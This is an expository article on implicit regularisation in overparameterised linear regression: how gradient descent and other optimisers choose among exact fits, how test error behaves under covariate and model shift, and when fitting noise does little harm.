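# Implicit regularisation by SGD in linear models, and whether it helps on shifted test data

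## Linear regression with more weights than data, and how a change of test data enters the error

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, such as a house price from floor area, age and distance to the station, or the pressure inside a patient's eye from thousands of genetic variants. Fitting the model usually means choosing the weights that minimise the squared error on the training examples. This problem normally has one solution when there are more examples than weights. When there are more weights than examples, as in much of genomics and modern machine learning, it has infinitely many. Each of these solutions is an interpolator, meaning that it reproduces every training label exactly, including any measurement error.

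Software still returns a single set of weights. In machine learning it usually finds them with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from a guess and makes small corrections, each based on one training example. Every exact fit has zero squared error on the training data, so any preference among them must come from the procedure, through where it starts, how large its steps are and when it stops. Researchers call such a preference implicit regularisation. In explicit regularisation, the user adds a penalty to the loss. The resulting solution from SGD often predicts well on new data of the same kind. Does it also predict well when the test data change?

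There is no general reason to expect a model that does well on familiar data to do well on shifted data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from British genetic records. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of them. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants. On participants from other backgrounds their errors varied much more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The experiment varied the inputs and did not vary the optimiser, so it is not evidence about which model SGD would choose.

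### The training problem

The standard model of the data is

y = xᵀw* + ε

where x is a vector of d inputs, w* holds the true weights, and ε is noise with variance σ² that averages zero at every x. The learner has n examples, with d larger than n. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector Y. An interpolator is then any w with Xw = Y. One exists almost surely once d exceeds n, as Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, note. Given one, adding any vector orthogonal to all the training inputs produces another. These fits differ in their test error, and Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, start from the observation that the choice of optimiser determines which of them comes out.

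Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, x = (1, 0.1). The true weights are (1, 1) and, for now, there is no noise, so the label is 1.1. The weights (1.1, 0) fit it exactly, as do (0, 11) and every other point on the line w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1.1. The true weights are also on that line, but the training example gives no way to tell them from the rest.

A wrong weight matters more when its input varies more. The covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] describes this variation. For any unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the average squared size of the input along u. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the average squared inputs along those directions. The list of eigenvalues is called the covariance spectrum. Theory in this area often assumes a few large eigenvalues (the head) followed by a great many small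 ones (the tail). In the two-weight case, suppose the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01.

E[xxᵀ] is a covariance only when the inputs have mean zero. Researchers usually centre the training inputs and still call E[xxᵀ] a covariance for the test inputs, even if their mean has shifted.

### Gradient descent, its relatives and ridge regression

Gradient descent (GD) uses all n examples at every step. Starting from w₀ = 0 with step size η, it repeats

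wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xwₜ − Y)

so each step moves the weights against the average gradient of the squared error. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dw/dt = −(1/n) Xᵀ(Xw − Y). Theorists like it because the step size drops out and only the total training time remains.

SGD replaces the average with a single example i:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η xᵢ(xᵢᵀwₜ − yᵢ)

Multi-pass SGD keeps drawing i at random from the same n examples for as long as the user likes. One-pass SGD uses each example once and then stops. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of one-pass SGD in which the step size halves after every n/log n examples.

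Ridge regression, the explicit alternative, minimises (1/n)‖Xw − Y‖² + α‖w‖² for a chosen penalty strength α. The solution is (XᵀX + nαI)⁻¹XᵀY.

GD and SGD update the weights by adding multiples of training inputs, so when they start at zero they can only reach weighted sums of those inputs. One-pass SGD has the same restriction, but it need not fit the training data. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a case with one training example, one informative input with variance γ, and d nuisance inputs with variance 1. When γ = 100 and d = 1,000, the paper's formulas give a test error of 0.83 for fitting the example exactly, on a scale where always predicting zero has error 1. The single SGD step that minimises test error brings it down to 0.09, but the squared error on the training example is then 81. That step is five times the largest step SGD could stably take if it revisited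 the example. One-pass SGD therefore can't be assumed to be a slightly unfinished version of an exact fit.

The phrase "implicit regularisation" covers three different effects. The first is the choice among exact fits. When GD starts from zero and runs for long enough, it converges to the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, though infinitely many others fit the training data equally well. The second comes from finite training. Stopping early, or using each example only once, leaves some directions only partly learned, much as a ridge penalty would. The third is a proposed effect of random sampling, in which the noise in SGD's steps itself favours better solutions. In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) ruled this out for multi-pass SGD on high-dimensional least squares, including on shifted test data.

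### Two ways the test data can change

The source is the distribution the training data are drawn from, and the target is the distribution the test data are drawn from. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Under model shift, that relation changes, so the target has its own best weights. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) uses "model shift" in this sense; other authors call it concept shift.

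*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example of each from lending. As an economy grows and wages rise, a lender sees more applicants with high incomes. This is covariate shift if the risk of default at a given income stays the same. Model shift occurs when that risk changes, as it can after a sudden change in loan policy or the wider economy.

The line between covariate shift and concept shift is not always clear. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down where the target contains inputs that the source never produces, because the source has no relation there to compare with. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives a real example in which a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its sick samples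 from patients and its healthy ones from university students. The samples included no healthy older men, whom the test would have to clear, so the startup could not tell from its data whether the relation between blood and disease stays the same for them.

Linear theory avoids this problem by assuming that y = xᵀw* + ε holds for every x, including inputs outside the source. This is a strong assumption. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the learner fits a straight line. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has slope 1; for inputs between 1 and 2, it has slope 3. The relation between x and y is the same in both cases, but for a linear learner the change of inputs amounts to a model shift. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by assuming that one w* minimises the error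 on both source and target, and *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the same assumption.

### The error on the target

Take covariate shift with a correct linear model, and any fixed weights w. On a target example the prediction misses the label by

xᵀw − y = xᵀ(w − w*) − ε

Square this and average over the target. The cross term disappears because the noise averages zero at every x. The term ε² contributes σ², which even the true weights cannot avoid. Subtract it, and what remains is the excess risk on the target:

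E_T[(xᵀ(w − w*))²] = (w − w*)ᵀ Σ_T (w − w*), where Σ_T = E_T[xxᵀ]

The formula is a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ_T. Each term is the squared component of the weight error w − w* along one eigenvector, multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue. Some papers also include a factor of one half.

For any fixed w, the excess risk depends on the target inputs only through their second moments, Σ_T. It is therefore the same for two targets with the same Σ_T, even if one is a smooth bell curve and the other a handful of isolated points. This is why *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) can allow any target with finite second moments. If the target inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the excess risk is the squared distance between w and w*, a special case that *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) uses.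 Estimating Σ_T requires no target labels, but w − w* remains unknown.

A shift in the mean also affects the error through Σ_T. If the inputs average zero and each is moved by a fixed vector m, Σ_T gains the term mmᵀ, which adds (mᵀ(w − w*))² to the excess risk. Even a small m can increase the error substantially if it points along the weight error w − w*. D'Amour and colleagues constructed such a shift for a related model, which has a fixed random layer in front of the trained weights. The shift roughly tripled the error of the model it was designed for but left almost unchanged the error of a second model that was equally accurate on the source and differed only in its random layer.

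Now return to the two weights and the single example. GD from zero can only add multiples of (1, 0.1), so it ends at the one multiple that fits the label, about (1.089, 0.109). Its weight error is (0.089, −0.891): nearly right in the strong direction, nearly all wrong in the weak one. On the source, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the excess risk is

1 × 0.089² + 0.01 × 0.891² ≈ 0.016

which is negligible for most purposes. On a target where both eigenvalues are 1, the same weights have an excess risk of 0.80, fifty times as much. A test set from the source would have given no hint of it, because the source inputs hardly vary in the direction where the weights are wrong. The change can also go the other way. If the target inputs do not vary in the weak direction at all, the excess risk falls to 0.008, half its value on the source. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation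 Under Covariate Shift*, found both outcomes with interpolators on real images: blurring the test images lowered the error, and adding noise to them raised it.

### Bias, variance and the cost of a changed relation

Real labels are noisy, and an exact fit absorbs the noise. Ridge regression, and GD from zero with a fixed step size and number of steps, have a convenient property here: the weights they return are linear in the labels. Training on Y = Xw* + ε gives the weights that noiseless labels would have given, ŵ(Xw*), plus the weights that the noise alone would have given, ŵ(ε). Averaging over the training noise removes the cross term, and the expected excess risk on the target splits in two:

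- bias: (ŵ(Xw*) − w*)ᵀ Σ_T (ŵ(Xw*) − w*)
- variance: E[ŵ(ε)ᵀ Σ_T ŵ(ε)]

Bias is the error that would remain if the labels had no noise, and variance is the error added by fitting the noise. The target covariance weights both, but they may lie in different directions. If the single training label has noise with variance 0.01, GD's fit has the following errors.

| Average squared input, strong and weak direction | Bias | Variance |
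|---|---|---|
| Source: 1 and 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.0098 |
| Target: 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.0099 |
| Target: 0.01 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.0002 |

The last target has the same two eigenvalues as the source, but with the directions exchanged. This multiplies the bias by fifty and divides the variance by fifty, so the spectrum alone does not determine the error. The noise level determines which change matters more. When the noise variance is raised from 0.01 to 1, the total excess risk is about 1.00 on the source but 0.81 on the exchanged target, so the shift now helps.

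Under model shift the target has its own best weights, v*, and the error to measure is the distance from w to v*. Mallinar and colleagues split the expected excess risk into the bias and variance above, a model-shift term (w* − v*)ᵀ Σ_T (w* − v*), and a cross term between bias and model shift. No training procedure can change the model-shift term, but the cross term can be negative. For example, a single input with variance 1 might have a true weight of 1 in the source and 0 in the target. A learner that recovers the source weight exactly then has an excess risk of 0 on the source and 1 on the target. If the learner stops at 0.3 instead, its excess risk is 0.49 on the source but only 0.09 on the target.

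## Which solution gradient descent reaches: the one with the smallest norm

In the two-weight example, GD started from zero could reach only one exact fit. The same holds for any number of weights and examples, and the proof uses only the two update rules.

### From a zero start to the minimum-norm interpolator

One step of SGD subtracts η(xᵢᵀwₜ − yᵢ)xᵢ from the weights. Everything before the final xᵢ is a single number, so the weights move along the training input whatever the step size and however large the error. A GD step subtracts (η/n)Xᵀ(Xwₜ − Y), which is a weighted sum of all the training inputs. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form

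w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ = Xᵀa

The set of all such sums is the span of the training inputs. It has at most n dimensions, out of d.

Suppose training goes on until the fit is exact, so that Xw = Y. Putting w = Xᵀa into this gives XXᵀa = Y, which is n equations in n unknowns. The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner products between training inputs, and it has an inverse as long as no training input is a weighted sum of the others. The only interpolator in the span is then

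ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

The solution ŵ is also the interpolator with the smallest norm. Any other interpolator can be written as ŵ + v. Both fit the same labels, so Xv = 0, which means v is orthogonal to every training input and hence to ŵ. By Pythagoras, the other interpolator has squared norm ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖².

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives this derivation for SGD. The formula uses only inner products, so it still works when d is very large. The paper reports solving the n equations directly for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a kernel (in effect a linear model on a very large set of derived features). The test error was 1.2%, and adding a penalty did not improve it.

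The proof assumes that training does reach an exact fit. For SGD this follows from a one-line calculation. Let w° be any interpolator. A step on example i changes the squared distance between the weights and w° by

−η(2 − η‖xᵢ‖²)(xᵢᵀwₜ − yᵢ)²

If the step size η is below 2/‖xᵢ‖² for every example, an SGD update never increases the distance from the weights to a solution that fits all the training data exactly, and it reduces that distance whenever the model does not yet fit the sampled example. SGD can keep a constant step size here because every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit, even when the labels are noisy, so the weights stop changing whichever example is sampled.

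Step size, batch size and the order of the examples do not appear in the formula for ŵ, so they affect whether and how fast training converges, but not which solution it reaches. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to momentum and to any loss that is smallest only when the prediction equals the label. The formula does not cover one-pass SGD, which may not end at an interpolator.

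### Other starting points

From a non-zero start w₀ the weights can reach only w₀ plus the span, and the limit is

w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(Y − Xw₀)

Gradient descent reaches the interpolator closest to the initial weights w₀. Training overwrites the part of w₀ that lies in the span of the data and leaves the orthogonal part unchanged. *Minnorm training* (2018) calls the directions orthogonal to the data the "frozen subspace" and proposes a training method that shrinks the weights there.

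Suppose there is one data point, x = (2, 1) with y = 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent can reach only multiples of (2, 1), and the multiple that fits is (2, 1) itself. Starting from (0, 5), it never moves, because 0 × 2 + 5 × 1 is already 5, so the gradient is zero. Starting from (0, 1), it converges to (1.6, 1.8).

The frozen part can be large even when every weight starts close to zero. If the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², the average squared length of the frozen part is s²(d − n), which is 99 for d = 10,000 weights, n = 100 examples and s = 0.1. The frozen part can affect test predictions even though it has no effect on training predictions.

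### The units of the inputs

The Euclidean norm of the weights depends on the units of the inputs, because changing an input's unit changes the size of its weight. Suppose the second feature above is a length, recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. The input becomes (2, 10), and GD from zero ends at about (0.096, 0.481). Converted back to centimetres, the weights are about (0.1, 4.8). The data and the algorithm have not changed and the fit is still exact, but nearly all of the prediction now comes from the second feature.

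In general, multiplying the second feature by s gives, in the original units,

(10/(4 + s²), 5s²/(4 + s²))

As s goes from nearly zero to very large values, the solution moves from (2.5, 0) to (0, 5). A feature recorded in larger numbers needs a smaller weight for the same effect, so relying on it adds less to the norm. Rotating the inputs makes no difference, since rotations preserve lengths. But unless all the labels are zero, a general linear change of coordinates can make any interpolator the minimum-norm one. The minimum-norm condition therefore doesn't rule out any interpolator until the coordinates are fixed, for example by standardising the features before training.

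The choice of unit can greatly affect excess risk when the test data change. Suppose all source inputs are multiples of (2, 1), so that every exact fit to the noiseless data point has zero excess risk on the source. Suppose also that only the second feature varies in the target, with variance 1. If the true weights are (2, 1), the excess risk on the target is 0 for the fit in centimetres and about 14.5 for the fit in millimetres. If the true weights are (0, 5), it is 16 in centimetres and about 0.04 in millimetres. Neither unit is better in both cases, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them, because both pairs of true weights would have produced the same labels.

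For the same reason, describing the implicit regularisation of GD as a preference for simple models is misleading unless "simple" is defined. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a measure of complexity as any ordering of predictors. Of the exact fits to the data point above, (2, 1) has the smallest Euclidean norm, (2.5, 0) uses only one feature, and (1.67, 1.67) has the smallest maximum weight, so each could be called the simplest under a different measure.

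### Other optimisers reach other fits

GD implicitly minimises the Euclidean norm because it adds gradients to the weights directly. Mirror descent adds them to a transformed copy of the weights, ∇ψ(w), where ψ is a convex function that the user chooses, so the transformed weights stay in the span. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that mirror descent, started at the minimum of ψ, converges to the interpolator with the smallest ψ if it converges to an exact fit. Step size again has no effect on the limit. Mirror descent is the same as GD when ψ is half the squared Euclidean norm.

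A different ψ gives exponentiated gradient, which keeps all weights positive by multiplying each one by a positive number at every step. On the data point above, starting from (0.001, 0.001), it ends near (2.48, 0.05), which is almost a one-feature model. Diagonal linear networks, in which each weight is a product of trained parameters, can also favour sparse solutions under ordinary GD.

| Procedure, trained on x = (2, 1), y = 5 | Final weights | Euclidean norm |
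|---|---|---|
| GD from (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| GD from (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| GD from (0, 0), second feature × 10 | (0.10, 4.81) | 4.81 |
| Exponentiated gradient from (0.001, 0.001) | (2.48, 0.05) | 2.48 |
| Coordinate descent from (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0), shrinking steps | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 |

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. In this example, coordinate descent ends at the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and sign descent ends at the fit with the smallest maximum weight. But a descent method does not always minimise the norm that defines its steps. Gunasekar and colleagues gave a case with two examples and three weights in which steepest descent, with step length measured in an ℓ₄⸝₃ norm, reached a solution that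 depended on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, the limit was not the interpolator closest to the start in that norm.

Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) found in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that if some multiple of sign(XᵀY) fits the data exactly, all three methods converge to it when started from zero. A single example always meets this condition, and on the data point above all three methods end at (1.67, 1.67), as sign descent does.

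Wilson and colleagues then built a classification problem on which this solution fails. The labels are 1 or −1. The first feature equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature that no other example has, and each negative example has five. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the adaptive solution gives each of the first three features a weight of 0.25. Its prediction for a new negative example is then −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the model classifies every new example as positive. The minimum-norm fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.97 and each constant feature about 0.01, and it classifies all new examples correctly. The paper describes the adaptive solution as "far simpler" than the one from gradient methods, which is another reason to be careful with the word "simple".

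This constructed example proves that the choice of optimiser can decide between success and failure, but not that GD usually does better. The paper also reported that adaptive methods did worse on real deep-learning tasks of the time, but later work suggests that this depends on the problem. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes a small neural network for which Adam comes closer to the best possible decision boundary than GD. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the data in that problem by less than six degrees, and Adam became worse than GD.

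In linear regression, rotating the axes can change which solution an adaptive method reaches. If we rotate them so that the data point (2, 1) lies along the first axis, the point becomes (√5, 0) and the method changes only the first weight. In the original coordinates, its solution is then (2, 1) instead of the (1.67, 1.67) it reaches without the rotation. GD makes the same predictions either way.

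The limit of an adaptive method usually has no known formula. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) studies linear models with more weights than examples under updates that transform the gradient. Under the paper's conditions, an Adam-like rule without momentum converges to an exact fit, but in its numerical experiments the fit changed with the step size. The paper also works out a related rule by hand for x = (1, 2), y = 0 and a start at (1, 1). GD ends at (0.4, −0.2), while the other rule ends at (1 + η) times that point for step sizes η between about 0.09 and 0.13. Clipping or normalising the gradient rescales the whole vector, so the weights stay in the span and reach the same limit as GD.

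The difference can also persist at small step sizes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compared optimisers on models whose weight matrix is a product of two trained matrices. On these models, GD tends towards solutions of low rank, not simply of small Euclidean norm. In recovering a planted 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements, Adam had a relative error of 0.57. The error fell to 0.20 when Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate with a single shared scale, which suggests that the separate scaling was the main cause. On four sets of hyperspectral images, Adam's fit stayed hundreds of times further from GD's than two GD runs were from each other, however small the steps. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) found that Adam's limit in linear classification can also depend on the batch size.

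### When a small norm means good predictions

Learning theory gives a reason to want small weights. Gerbelot and colleagues explain that, on normalised data, the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier grows with the square of the largest norm allowed, not with the number of weights. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a related guarantee for the minimum-norm interpolator, provided its norm does not grow quickly as data accumulate.

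Such results help only if some accurate predictor has a small norm, which Gerbelot and colleagues stress is an assumption about the world. By the "no free lunch" theorem, every learning rule does little better than guessing on some distribution, even though a perfect predictor exists for it.

When the data are linear and noiseless, with Y = Xw*, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs, so it omits any part of w* outside that span. If the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the span of n examples is a random n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional weight space, and the projection keeps on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the excess risk is on average 90% of that of a model that always predicts zero. Making w* shorter does not change this percentage, because both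 risks shrink by the same factor.

So the norm of w* must be judged relative to the amount of variation that w* explains. On the source, the predictions of w* have mean square w*ᵀΣw*. Dividing this by ‖w*‖² gives an average of the eigenvalues of Σ, weighted by how much of w* lies along each eigenvector. This ratio is high when w* lies mostly in the head, so having a small norm for the variation explained is the same condition as being aligned with the head.

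The bounds that Wu and colleagues collect for ridge regression cover the minimum-norm interpolator as the case of zero penalty. Under regularity conditions on the inputs, and up to constant factors, the bias on the source is

r² Σᵢ≤ₖ (w*ᵢ)²/λᵢ + Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ(w*ᵢ)², with r = (1/n) Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ

Here w*ᵢ is the component of w* along the i-th eigenvector, and the head is the first k directions. The second sum is all of the signal in the tail, which is the error the procedure would make if it learned nothing there. Suppose there are 100 examples, ten head directions with eigenvalue 10, and 10,000 tail directions with eigenvalue 0.01, so that r = 1. A signal of variance 1 along one head direction requires a weight of 0.32, and the bias is about 0.01. The same signal along one tail direction requires a weight of 10, and the bias is about 1.

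When data are scarce, the minimum-norm solution can be far from the best available, even if the true weights align with the high-variance directions. In the stylised model of Ranade and Sahai, the true weight vector is short and lies entirely in one direction of variance 100, alongside 50,000 nuisance directions of variance 1. Yet with 500 examples the minimum-norm interpolator learns only half of the true weight, and its test error is 0.25 on a scale where predicting zero scores 1. The best predictor in the span of the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples. It overshoots the training labels, which takes a larger norm than fitting them exactly.

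The norm of a trained model is also not a reliable sign of its quality. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. The two norms belong to different sets of features, so by the scaling argument there was little reason to expect the model with the smaller norm to generalise better. But a large norm can be harmless even within one set of features. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proved that overparameterised linear models can have training and test errors near zero with arbitrarily large weights. For a finite test set, this is because adding to the weights a huge vector orthogonal to all training and test inputs changes none of the predictions.

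Varma and Hassibi calculated whether another norm would be a better default for Gaussian inputs and test data from the source, as n and d grow in proportion. They compared interpolators that minimise a sum of convex functions, one for each weight. If the true weights are independent Gaussian draws, the Euclidean norm is optimal when the labels have no noise or the inputs vary equally in all directions. It also does surprisingly well when the true weights have a different structure. If the true weights are ±1, minimising the largest absolute weight recovers them exactly from noiseless labels once n reaches about half of d, but it does worse than the Euclidean norm when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If only 30% of the true weights are non-zero, minimising the sum of absolute weights beats the Euclidean norm at some sample sizes when the noise is 0.3, but does clearly worse at 0.7.

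Minimising the Euclidean norm is far from optimal when the noise is large and the eigenvalues are unequal. The best choice is then close to minimising wᵀΣw, which penalises weights much less in directions with small eigenvalues than in directions with large ones. This pushes the label noise into directions where the source inputs hardly vary, which could increase the error on a target whose inputs do vary there.

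## When fitting the noise does little harm

An interpolator fits its training labels exactly, including the noise, but in some linear problems it still predicts almost as well as the true weights. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which covariance spectra allow this for the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution that GD reaches when it starts from zero. They call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still goes to zero as the amount of training data grows. Their test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

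### Where the noise goes

Suppose the true weights are zero, so the labels are pure noise with variance σ². There are 100 training examples, and each input has 10,000 independent coordinates with variance 1. The squared length of an input is then about 10,000, while the inner product of two different inputs is only around 100 in size.

To fit the noise εᵢ in one label, the minimum-norm interpolator adds roughly (εᵢ/10,000)xᵢ to the weights. This changes the prediction at xᵢ by εᵢ, as an exact fit requires, but the prediction at a new input by only about 1% of εᵢ. The hundred contributions have random signs, so their mean squares add, and their combined mean square on new inputs is about 100 × 0.01² × σ² = 0.01σ². In general, for n training examples and d directions of equal variance, it is about σ²n/d.

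Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, call this case "essentially high-dimensional". But the model can't learn much signal either, since it keeps only a fraction n/d of the squared length of w*, which is 1% here.

Ordinary least-squares regression on k input variables learns when the number of examples, n, is much larger than k. If the noise has variance σ², the error it causes in the predictions on the training examples is the projection of the n noise values onto a k-dimensional subspace. The expected squared length of this projection is kσ², so the mean squared error due to noise is kσ²/n per example. It is about the same on new examples.

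Benign overfitting needs a few high-variance directions (the head) in which the model can learn the signal, and many low-variance directions (the tail) over which it can spread the noise. Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate this by fitting 60 noisy measurements of cos(3x) with 2,000 features, cos(x), cos(2x) and so on. When the features all have the same size, the minimum-norm curve passes through every point but is close to zero elsewhere. When they divide the m-th feature by m, which changes only the features' units, the low-frequency features fit the signal and the high-frequency ones fit the noise.

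### Two ways to count tail directions

For a head of k directions, Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks of the tail:

r_k = (Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and R_k = (Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ²

If all tail eigenvalues are equal, r_k and R_k both equal the number of tail directions. If they are unequal, both are smaller, and a single large eigenvalue lowers r_k more than R_k. For a tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01, r_k is 101 and R_k is about 5,100.

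The rank r_k determines where the head ends. Bartlett and colleagues choose the smallest k for which r_k exceeds n by a certain constant factor. With 100 examples, an r_k of 101 is too small, so the direction with eigenvalue 1 has to join the head. The tail that remains has an r_k of 10,000. Up to constant factors, the variance is then

σ² (k/n + n/R_k)

Here k/n measures the error from ordinary regression in the head, and n/R_k measures the error from the noise in the tail. To derive n/R_k, let S be the sum of the tail eigenvalues. When r_k is large, the tail parts of the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about S. Fitting the noise then gives tail direction i a weight with mean square nσ²λᵢ/S². Each direction adds λᵢ times its mean square weight to the excess risk, so the tail adds nσ²Σλᵢ²/S² in total, which equals σ²n/R_k.

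Conversely, if k must reach some constant fraction of n before r_k is big enough, the excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ², however many examples there are.

### The tail as a built-in ridge penalty

The tail also affects what the model learns in the head. The minimum-norm solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y, and XXᵀ is the sum of a head part and a tail part. Since the tails of the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, the tail part is close to S times the identity matrix. Writing X_h for the head columns of X, the head weights are therefore approximately

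X_hᵀ(X_hX_hᵀ + S·I)⁻¹Y

This is ridge regression on the head alone, with penalty strength α = S/n. Nobody chose the penalty; it comes from the variance of the inputs in the tail. (S/n is the quantity r in the bias bound for the minimum-norm interpolator, and is not the same as r_k.)

The penalty multiplies the weight in direction i by about λᵢ/(λᵢ + S/n). This factor should be close to 1 in the head, but it is close to zero in the tail, so the model loses any signal there. A good fit therefore requires a tail with many directions but not too much total variance. R_k must be large compared with n, and S/n must be small compared with the head eigenvalues that carry the signal.

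### A worked spectrum, and the peak at d = n

Suppose there are 100 examples and the label noise has variance 1. The head has ten directions with eigenvalue 10, and a signal with variance 1 is spread evenly over them. The tail has a total variance of 100, shared equally among its directions, so S/n = 1. With 10,000 tail directions, k/n + n/R_k = 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

That estimate holds only up to constant factors. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use an approximation without unknown constants, in which the test error, including the noise in the test labels, is

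[Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² λᵢ(w*ᵢ)² + σ²] / [1 − (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ²], with Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Lᵢ is the fraction of the i-th weight that the model learns. For an exact fit, κ is the number that makes these fractions add up to n. It is close to S/n when the tail is long, and zero when there are no more weights than examples. The formula gives the following results for different numbers of tail directions.

| Weights | Tail directions | Bias | Variance |
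|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (half the head) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 100 | 0.001 | 10.1 |
| 210 | 200 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 10,010 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

As the number of weights grows, the error falls, rises to a peak at d = n, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The first fall is the familiar benefit of including all the relevant inputs. The second fall is surprising, and *A note on benign overfitting* (Chen, 2024) briefly explains how adding dimensions can lower the error when the number of examples stays fixed.

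At the peak there is exactly one interpolator, so a preference for small norms makes no difference. The training inputs barely vary along some combinations of coordinates, and fitting the noise there requires enormous weights. Adding tail directions allows exact fits with smaller weights. With 10,000 tail directions, the minimum-norm interpolator does about as well as ordinary regression on the ten informative inputs alone, even though it fits every noisy label. With only 200, its excess risk is about 1, no better than always predicting zero.

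Zhou, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, measure the harm by dividing the test error of the interpolator by that of ridge regression with the best penalty. By the formula above, this ratio is about 1.003 with 10,000 tail directions and 1.7 with 200.

If the signal lies in the 10,000 tail directions instead of the head, the variance is still 0.10 but the bias is 1.08. This is worse than always predicting zero, because the unlearned part of the signal acts as extra label noise.

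### When the built-in penalty is too strong

If each of the 10,000 tail eigenvalues is 0.1 instead of 0.01, R_k doesn't change, but S/n rises from 1 to 10. The interpolator then learns only about half of each head weight, and the bias rises to about 0.27. Adding an ordinary ridge penalty would shrink the weights further.

Tsigler and Bartlett proved that the best ridge penalty can be negative in such cases, because a negative penalty cancels part of the built-in one. It is sufficient that the noise is weak, the tail contains little signal, and the effective rank jumps to far above n at the end of the head. A negative penalty never reduces the variance, so it helps only when shrinkage is the main problem.

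The built-in penalty also explains why the interpolator in Ranade and Sahai's model learned only half of the true weight from 500 examples. The 50,000 nuisance directions make S/n equal to 100, the same as the informative eigenvalue. Nearly all the error comes from this shrinkage, and label noise would do little harm because k/n + n/R_k is only 0.012.

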